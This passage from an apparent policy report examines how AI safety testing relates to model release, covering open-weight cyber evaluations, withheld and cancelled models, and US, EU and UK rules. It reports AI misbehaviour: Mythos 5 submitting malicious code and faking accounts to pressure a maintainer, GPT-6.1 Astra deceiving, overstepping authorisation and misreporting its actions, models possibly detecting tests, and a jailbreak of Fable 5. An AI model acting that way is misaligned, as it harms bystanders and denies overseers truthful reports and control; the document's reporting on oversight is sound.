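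METR used the models through outside hosting services, as an ordinary customer would, and reported no retraining. The published weights allowed it to choose a host other than DeepSeek, but its tests fell far short of what open weights permit. AISI also did no special elicitation for its open-weight tests in 2026, and thinks it slightly underestimated those models as a result. Even so, it found that GLM-5.2 matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. Safeguards barely interfered with the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers asked again.

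For Kimi K3, the institutes managed to report before the release became irreversible. Moonshot opened the model to the public as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI came out on 23 July, a week after the hosted release and four days before that deadline. It compared Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2 and with the American models that were best at hacking:

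| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps completed in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, on average | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Attacks that gained full control, out of 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser | 0 | not given | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 finished the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards never stopped it from trying. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company systems if someone directed it and gave it a way in. They called the assessment preliminary because Moonshot's hosting setup limited which tests they could run.

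Moonshot could still have held the weights back at that point, but it released them. Callahan (2026), in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’*, dates the release to 27 July and gives the size of the weights as about 1.56 terabytes. Few university groups have the hardware to run a model that large, so many researchers will depend on a hosting service for open models too.

Two weeks later, *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared Moonshot's own service with the published weights running on another company's servers. Outsiders can't make this comparison with a closed model, and it can help show how much of a model's good behaviour comes from the provider's filter. But the version without the filter also had the model's reasoning switched off, so a difference between the two could come from either change.

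The table shows how long the public had each model before these results appeared:

| Model | First public release | Results | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 December 2024 | METR, 12 February 2025 | 48 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | METR, 5 March 2025 | 44 days |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | METR, 27 June 2025 | 30 days |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026, hosted | UK AISI / CAISI, 23 July 2026 | 7 days |
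| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026, hosted; weights on 27 July | Agarwal, 10 August 2026 | 25 days; 14 from the weights |

### How far academic testing trails

Most academic work takes far longer. In *Frontier Lag*, first posted in May 2026 and revised in September, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far the models in published studies were behind the best ones available. They searched a research database for papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026 and found 112,303 candidates. They then used an AI model to select 18,574 that tested a named model on a practical task in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding.

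For each paper, they compared the most capable model tested with the most capable model the public could use at the time of the test. They measured capability with an index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks and sets GPT-5 at 150 points. Across the 12,668 papers they could score, the median gap was 10.45 points. That is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart. The gap grew by about four points a year. Only 17% of the papers had tested the most capable model available.

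The size of the gap depends heavily on a guess about when testing took place. Fewer than one in five of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could read gave the date of testing. For the rest, they generally assumed that it took place 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raised the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a full year lowered it to 3.83. The median was 3.52 in the 746 scored papers that gave a date. These papers may not be typical, but the true gap could well be much smaller than the headline figure.

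Most of the papers also test whether a model is useful for some job, not whether it is dangerous, so they are indirect evidence about safety research. And many people use cheaper or free versions rather than the best model available. Gringras and Salahshoor planned a comparison with models that cost less but did not carry it out. Their study does show that academics often draw conclusions about "AI" from models well behind the frontier. They estimate that about half of the abstracts generalised in this way.

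*Frontier Lag* does not separate the possible causes of the gap, such as cost, limited access and slow publication. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) comes closer by splitting the delay into stages. In 545 journal articles with usable dates, the newest model tested had been out for a median of 299 days at submission. Review, revision and production took a median of another 137 days. Among articles published after a newer model had replaced the one they tested, about 80% were already out of date when submitted. Faster peer review would therefore remove only the smaller part of the delay. Preprints avoid that part, but the newest model they tested had still been out for a median of 218 days.

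The 299 days include choosing a model, getting funds, running the tests, writing, and sometimes rejection by another journal. In medicine, the choice of model seems to matter more than the length of the study. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that randomised trials tested much older models than other studies, mainly because 62% of the trials used a model family that its developer had stopped updating. Among studies of families still being updated, trials were no further behind than the rest, although there were only 22 such trials.

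All three studies count these delays from when the public could first use a model. A late system card could add to them, but not by much for a typical academic paper, since the 22-day wait for Gemini 2.5 Pro's card is short compared with 299 days. A late card affects fast testers far more. METR published its DeepSeek results 30 to 48 days after release, so a team working at that speed on Grok 4.20, whose card apparently came after 49 days, would have finished without seeing xAI's results.

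## What happens to outside scrutiny when testing comes first?

If a developer tests a model and then cancels it, delays it or gives it only to a few chosen organisations, the public is safer from that model, but most of the people who might have checked the developer's account can't use the model to do so.

OpenAI set the precedent with GPT-2, a text generator it announced in February 2019. It published only a small version at first because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. Critics accused the company of seeking publicity and complained that they could not test claims about a model they did not have. In August, two researchers from Brown University trained and published their own copy, which gave outsiders a way to check the claims. Hardly anyone outside the big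 developers could afford to copy a leading model today.

In an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Dario Amodei said Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, because the company was unsure whether the model was safe.

### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said the model's hacking skills made it too risky for general release. It gave access only to approved members of Project Glasswing, its cybersecurity programme.

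In *Dario's weird race to the top*, Bau (2026) praised the company the next day for pausing when there was "real money to be made" and urged people not to be cynical about it. Airbus Protect (2026), a company that sells security services, advised its readers to look past the marketing. Neither could settle the matter without testing the model. A warning that a product is dangerously capable also advertises it, and restricting access makes the warning hard to refute. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, reports that people disagreed about the model but governments agreed they needed independent verification.

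The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had early access to the model, so it could provide some outside scrutiny. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published within about a week of the announcement, AISI called the model "a step up over previous frontier models". It found that Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a prepared system and find a hidden piece of text. No model could complete challenges at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

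This was a real check on Anthropic's account. AISI had been running such tests since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with earlier models on the same tasks, and it published its results. The developer Willison (2026) wrote in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* that the results backed up Anthropic's claims. He also cited the writer Drew Breunig's observation that, as with GPT-5.5, the model did better the more tokens AISI used, so an attacker with more money might get further.

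AISI's test results support Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually good at hacking. They don't settle whether it was too dangerous to release, which also depends on how well Anthropic's safeguards would have worked and how well real companies defend themselves. Sceptical academics couldn't rerun the tests because, unlike AISI, they didn't have access to the model.

A month later AISI tested a newer checkpoint. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three. With so few attempts, chance could explain the rise. But the new version was also the first model to complete a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts. Anthropic was improving a model that most people could not use, and AISI was one of the few outside organisations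 that could measure the change.

In June, Anthropic released a model of this class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public with extra safeguards. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei defended the company's record in October by saying that it had held Mythos back for four months. Only about two months passed between the April announcement and the release of Fable 5, so Amodei may have been counting from late February, when Anthropic's staff first had the model.

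### Claude Mythos 5.1 and the UK institute

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that the company had not given AISI access to the model before launch, although it had given access to comparable American organisations. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeats the story but notes that it has not verified it.

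The British government did not deny the report. In ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, a Cabinet Office spokesperson says AISI continues to work with its partners, "including Anthropic", and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release the previous week. Anthropic did not respond to ITPro and has not publicly explained its decision.

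The Financial Times called it the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch. That is doubtful, since Google shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing it in 2025. ITPro claims only that it was a first for Anthropic's models.

According to the Financial Times, British officials feared that American AI companies were becoming protectionist and aligning with the Trump administration. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes a fear in Britain that only Washington would review the most advanced models. These fears had some basis, since the US government had temporarily barred foreign users from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June and was still refusing to publish its AI security framework in September. But none of this shows why Anthropic left AISI out. It might have been short of time or in a dispute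 over terms.

The consequences are the same whatever the motive. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI has more capacity overall than its American counterpart, CAISI. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth". AISI could still test Fable 5.1, the public version of the same model, but Fable's stricter safeguards would have left the institute in much the same position as an independent researcher.

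AISI's work on the previous model, Mythos 5, shows what Anthropic's critics stood to lose. In July, during one of the institute's hacking tests, Mythos 5 acted against real people who were not part of the test. According to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI and Anthropic then investigated separately. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Better training might have made the newer models safer, or they might have detected that they were being tested. If Anthropic alone had been able to investigate, the public would have heard only its explanation, with no second investigation to compare it with.

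The Next Web suggested that the next launch would show whether Mythos 5.1 was an exception. AISI tested a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2, and drew on that testing in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December. This suggests that Anthropic had not adopted a policy of excluding AISI. It also shows how much the arrangement depends on the developer, which could exclude AISI from one launch and include it in the next without explaining either decision.

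### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI has both delayed a model after testing and cancelled one. In August 2026 it paused parts of its work on GPT-6 Astra because of the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it restarted its large training run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements. It started releasing the model on 3 September but, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026), limited the strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before the public release, and other researchers could examine the ordinary version within days.

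Its successor never came out. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped plans to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and the company confirmed this the same day. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, blamed high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the task without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, names two evaluations in which the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra:

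- One tested whether the model stayed within what the user had authorised it to do.
- The other tested whether it reported accurately what it had done.

These failures are worse in combination, because a user can undo the damage if an agent admits to overstepping its instructions, but may not know there is anything to undo if the agent gives a false account of its actions. This was more serious because the model's main selling point was handling tasks without human help. OpenAI expected it to be much better at this, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

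OpenAI explained the decision in statements to journalists, not in a system card. The next day, the Science Media Centre, a British press office, published *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. In it, Fazl Barez of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative pointed out that OpenAI had not publicly said what it meant by staying in scope and authorisation, and offered his own interpretation. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, noted that the information released did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

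The experts still welcomed the decision. Baronchelli found it odd that anyone would debate it, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes it knew sometimes failed. The Bishop of Oxford had used a similar comparison against Google, but the comparison fits better here because OpenAI says it found the fault. Barez called the news "great" but wanted independent oversight, so that such choices would not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield considered it a small step and called for government-led regulation. He thought slowing down was irrelevant, while Baronchelli wanted companies to slow deployment until they had dealt with the risks.

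OpenAI's account is broadly credible, because the company gave up a product it had planned to sell within weeks and admitted that its newest model was in some ways worse than the one before. A company could also cite safety when it drops a model for being disappointing or too expensive to run. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did so, but outsiders can't test its explanation. Although they can measure how often GPT-6 Astra oversteps its instructions, they can't measure how much worse GPT-6.1 was.

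The missing results also matter for later models. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may not fix the underlying cause. To judge whether OpenAI has fixed that cause in a later model, an outsider would need to know how GPT-6.1 behaved in those tests and whether any improvement carries over to different tests. OpenAI could publish this information without releasing the model.

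### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that AI companies should slow down enough to develop the technology safely, and described what Anthropic was doing about it. News reports ran several of these decisions together. CyberScoop and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, both presented the six-week delay as a delay to a release. In the passage that StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces from the essay, it applies to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei described three separate measures:

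| What Anthropic held back | Its reason | When it would end |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | To protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment | After at least six weeks, from November to January, or later if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress |
| General release of new frontier models | The classifiers that detect misuse were not good enough for more capable models | When the classifiers have improved |
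| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls | Amodei described this delay in the past tense |

Anthropic had not yet trained the model at the time of the six-week delay, so the delay was not a case of testing a model and then holding it back. The pause on general release is closer to OpenAI's decisions because it followed from a finding that existing safeguards fell short.

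Amodei said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one caused the pretraining delay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on more capable ones. Nolan reports that Amodei wants a longer wait for the whole industry, perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

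Some readers wondered how anyone could tell whether the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and be about to use its computing power for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be so scandalous that an employee would expose it. The risk of exposure offers some protection, but more against an outright lie than against presenting a normal gap in the schedule as a sacrifice.

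Amodei argued that the delay put Anthropic at a disadvantage, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, the delay is better evidence of sincerity than a promise would be. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that Anthropic's shares still closed 15.9% higher that day, less than two weeks after the company went public. Investors may have been reacting to something else, and a share price is a poor measure of a research lead.

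METR, SecureBio and Accenture are best placed to check, since their staff have "employee-like access" inside Anthropic. They could in principle find out whether a training run had stopped and what the company would otherwise have done. They would find it harder to judge whether the delay had achieved its purpose, because it ends when Anthropic is satisfied. Part of Amodei's case for the company is that publishing detailed analyses of risk helps society oversee AI better. A published standard for security and alignment, written before January, would let outsiders judge whether Anthropic had met it.

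### Who is left to check

Testing first gave OpenAI the chance to stop GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer used it, but the cancellation also kept the model out of independent researchers' reach. How much outsiders could check differed widely between the five cases:

| Model | What the developer did | Outsiders who could test it | What everyone else had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Limited preview | AISI and chosen partners | A system card and AISI's results |
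| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Limited preview | American bodies before launch, according to the Financial Times; approved partners afterwards | A system card, and Fable 5.1 with stricter safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra | Slowed, then released in stages | AISI before public release; customers afterwards | A system card |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | None known | Statements to the press |
| Anthropic's next model | Pretraining delayed | None, as the model did not exist yet | Amodei's essay |

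Outside scrutiny can continue while a model is held back, as it did with Mythos Preview. A public institute tested the model using its own methods and published the results within days. For most purposes, this was a better check than a few hundred customers trying the model would have been. But it depended on Anthropic giving the institute access, which the company reportedly did not do five months later. When developers or governments decide who may test a model, they also influence what testers can find. An institute that wants access to the next model has a reason to be tactful about the current one, though AISI's report on Mythos 5 suggests that it has not held back so far.

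A wider release is not always better. Thousands of independent researchers would have learned more about Mythos Preview than AISI could alone, but criminals would have had it too. Developers have much less reason to keep test results secret. They may need to leave out details that would help an attacker, but they can usually say which tests a model failed, by how much, and which outsiders saw the evidence.

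This will matter more if developers stop releasing their best models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who describe a debate at both companies about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. Some insiders want to stop training new ones altogether. If the companies' staff used new models for research but the models were never released, no launch would prompt a system card, and outsiders would have no public product to test. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and some of the most serious safety incidents so far, including a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, involved unreleased models.

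## What do laws and public commitments say about the order?

A developer that releases a leading AI model in California or the European Union must now have a safety report ready at launch, and New York will have a similar rule from January 2027. In California the developer has to publish the report. In the EU it sends the report to a regulator, which can accept it up to three weeks late. Neither the companies' earlier promises nor the US government's 2026 arrangements with them set a deadline for a report.

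### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House, and eight more joined them that September. The companies promised "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their release", which puts testing, including some by outsiders, before release. They also committed to "publishing reports for all new significant model public releases", but set no deadline. A company that publishes its report a month after release still meets this commitment as worded, though the stated purpose was to help users understand the systems they are using.

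The commitments cover only models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", and it is unclear whether "current" means 2023 or the day of each release. OpenAI said it gave GPT-4.1 no system card because it was not a frontier model. That reason is valid only if "current" means the day of release, because GPT-4.1 was well ahead of anything available in 2023.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including xAI, which had not joined the White House commitments. They agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models at several stages, "including before deploying that model or system". They also agreed to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" and to be open with the public about how they carried out the commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. The commitments again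 set no deadline for a report. They also don't define "deploying", so the British parliamentarians who wrote to Google in 2025 asked it to adopt a definition.

A company that breaks either set of promises faces only criticism. Companies had no stricter rules on timing than these promises when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI released Grok 4.

### The EU's deadline and its exceptions

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it presumes to be those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers must evaluate these models and reduce any "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out steps for meeting these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must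 still obey the Act and show that it does so in some other way.

Signatories promise to complete a full risk assessment before placing a model on the market, and to go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. They must also give a "Model Report" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, "by the time they place a model on the market". Under the Act, placing a model on the market means first supplying it in the EU as part of a business, whether or not anyone pays. A free "experimental" release to the European public therefore appears to count, but a preview that people in the EU cannot use does not.

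The Code has two important exceptions. A company may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith, but the company must immediately send an interim report explaining why it thinks the release is acceptable. A company can also do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. Google made a similar argument for its Flash models, but the Code sets conditions. The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be no more than negligibly higher than the earlier model's, and the company must know of no other difference that would raise the risk. Gemini 3.5 Flash might not have met the first condition, because it beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on several tests.

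Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it qualifies as similarly safe or the company has searched early and found nobody suitable. The Code's figure of 20 business days for most evaluations is stricter than current practice. After launch, signatories must give some independent evaluators free access for further testing. However, *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, objects that the Code calls for "appropriate access" without defining it.

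Signatories to the Code publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the Code sets no date for publishing it, so the public may not see a report on launch day.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines for breaking the Act can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Code is voluntary, but a signatory that ignores it loses its simplest way of showing that it complies with the Act.

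### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with, deploying" a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one.

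Smaller developers need only cover basics in the report, such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card with this information counts as the report.

The definition of "deploy" settles most arguments about previews. A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Public previews, limited previews for business partners and publication of weights all count. Access given primarily for developing or evaluating the model does not, so OpenAI can let METR test an unreleased model without publishing anything. A company could try to call its first customers evaluators, but that would be hard to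 defend once anyone can sign up.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, use third parties and decide whether to deploy. It does not list compulsory tests or require developers to give outsiders access. If a developer commits in its framework to running certain tests before deployment, skipping them is a violation even if its transparency report is on time. A developer with a vague framework has more freedom. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, but the public cannot read these.

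Only the state's Attorney General can bring a case, and only against a large developer. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025. It would have banned a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a hundred deaths. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows SB 53. It drops the ban and requires large developers to publish their report by the time they deploy the model. They must report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

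### A preview for the US government

Federal policy in 2026 has dealt with what the government sees before a release rather than what the public can read. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the Commerce Department's CAISI, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to "covered frontier models" for "up to 30 days" before sharing them with any other trusted partner. The government would therefore get access before even a limited release. But 30 days is a maximum, so two days would also satisfy the order. *President Trump Signs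 Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a note by the law firm Taft, reports that an earlier draft proposed 90 days and that the White House postponed a planned signing over concerns about American competitiveness.

The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. The definition does not take biological risks or deceptive behaviour into account. This part of the order cannot be used to create a compulsory licence or approval for releasing a model, so a developer that declines the preview does not break any rule.

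RUSI distinguishes three groups that want access to new models: governments, independent evaluators who test safety, and companies that use the models to defend their own systems. The order provides for governments and companies defending their systems, but not for independent evaluators. It also does not require anyone to publish the results of the government's tests.

### The order to suspend Claude Fable 5

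Ten days after the order was signed, the government showed that it could force a model off the market without a licensing system. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick directed the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to exclude only those users, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), from a lawsuit discussed below, Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply. The government relied on an export-control power that, according to the complaint, it had never used to control access to an AI model.

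Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had shown the government a jailbreak, which consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and found that other public models could discover them too.

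Fable 5 had more outside testing than most models. According to Anthropic, its own staff, the US government, the UK institute and private organisations spent thousands of hours in the weeks before the launch trying to break the model's safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that every model has narrow jailbreaks, so recalling models over them would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That is a strong argument if the flaw was as minor as Anthropic described, but the company had an obvious interest in playing it down, and the government did not publish its evidence.

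Anthropic also wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. The directive was not based on any rule about the order of testing and release, so Anthropic could not have avoided it by publishing a report earlier or giving evaluators another week.

The government first let a group of unnamed "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Independent researchers had been able to test Fable 5 for three days before the suspension stopped them.

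### The unpublished testing framework

The government finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Officials presented the framework to companies on 4 August but did not intend to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Attendees could not scan or photograph the document, so companies have largely had to work from memory, as Axios reported in September.

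Its sources said important questions remained open, including how a developer should approach the government, who reviews the models, and which models are covered. One source summed up the definition of a covered model as "you know when you're making a new frontier model". The framework also had no procedure for telling the public about incidents that a model causes before release, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

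Some companies were already working with the government before the framework was complete. Forlini (2026) notes in Fortune that officials worked closely with OpenAI before the general release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google gave them a cybersecurity model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before releasing it. But outsiders cannot tell whether a particular model went through the process, how long the government had it, or what the test results were.

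Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law on access to government records. It sued four agencies on 1 September. It also sought the participants' names, their terms of participation, and the legal authority for the arrangement, but not the classified tests. It mainly argues that the framework in effect sets rules about who may release a model, when and to whom, and that Congress, the courts and excluded companies cannot check rules they have not seen. It adds that safety researchers can't tell whether the government tests for the problems they are finding, so researchers and the government may duplicate each other's work or leave the same gap.

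The demand for publication had wide political support. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, sent the president a letter on 9 September. They accepted that the government might have good reason to withhold some passages, but said it must disclose the standards and the procedure. They also warned that a framework known only to the largest developers would put smaller ones at a disadvantage.

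The lawsuit has so far revealed little. The first release ran to 132 pages, and Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost all of it blacked out. On 30 October the government refused to hand over any of the 30 further records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that this came despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's list:

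- a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, which the government cites as the record on its legal authority
- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in all, naming trusted partners cleared for early access

The government is withholding the framework partly under a national security exemption, which covers only properly classified information. According to Protect Democracy, however, a White House official acknowledged in August that the framework was not classified, but said this did not mean the administration would "broadcast" such things to everyone. Officials may have classified the document since then, or part of it may have been classified all along. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

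The government has a good case for keeping the test questions secret, because a developer who knew them could train a model to pass. That doesn't explain why it would need to hide how long a review lasts or who takes part. The government says the trusted partners come from confidential customer lists, so they are probably mostly businesses that want to use the models, not researchers who want to evaluate them.

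### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator to check it too, and have a board committee oversee the whole arrangement.

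The accord gives an outside auditor a role, but does not require the auditor to finish before a release or to publish anything. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalised self-regulation with a vague reference to possible future laws. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed dates for four central goals of the accord (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). Each company is to set up its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December. The remaining dates, for control standards and board reviews, fall in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). Faisal (*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*,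 2026) notes that a company faces no penalty for missing them. A company could meet every deadline and still release its next model before the new auditor had looked at it.

### Bills before Congress

Congress has not passed a law on this, but Transformer described three major proposals in early December. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would also leave stronger state laws in place.

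Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would do the most to put evaluation before release, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. A late evaluation would delay the release, whereas in California a developer can launch as soon as its report is ready, whatever the report contains. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see a model long before its release. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months.

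Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October. It would let the government block a model only by persuading a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. That standard is hard to meet before release, when there is the least evidence of what a model does in use. The bill would also override some state laws, although Anthropic said it would rewrite that part.

### Should Britain make testing compulsory?

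The UK AI Security Institute has more experience testing unreleased models than almost any other public body, but it has no legal right to see them. AI minister Kanishka Narayan defended this voluntary system to Parliament on 8 July 2026. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), Narayan said the institute already received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment. Narayan did not rule out future legislation.

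Five days later the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, published the opposite case. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises it. The institute praised the government testers as world-class but argued that they depend on companies' cooperation and have no link to anyone who can act on what they find. It proposed a dedicated regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for public release and step in when it identified harm.

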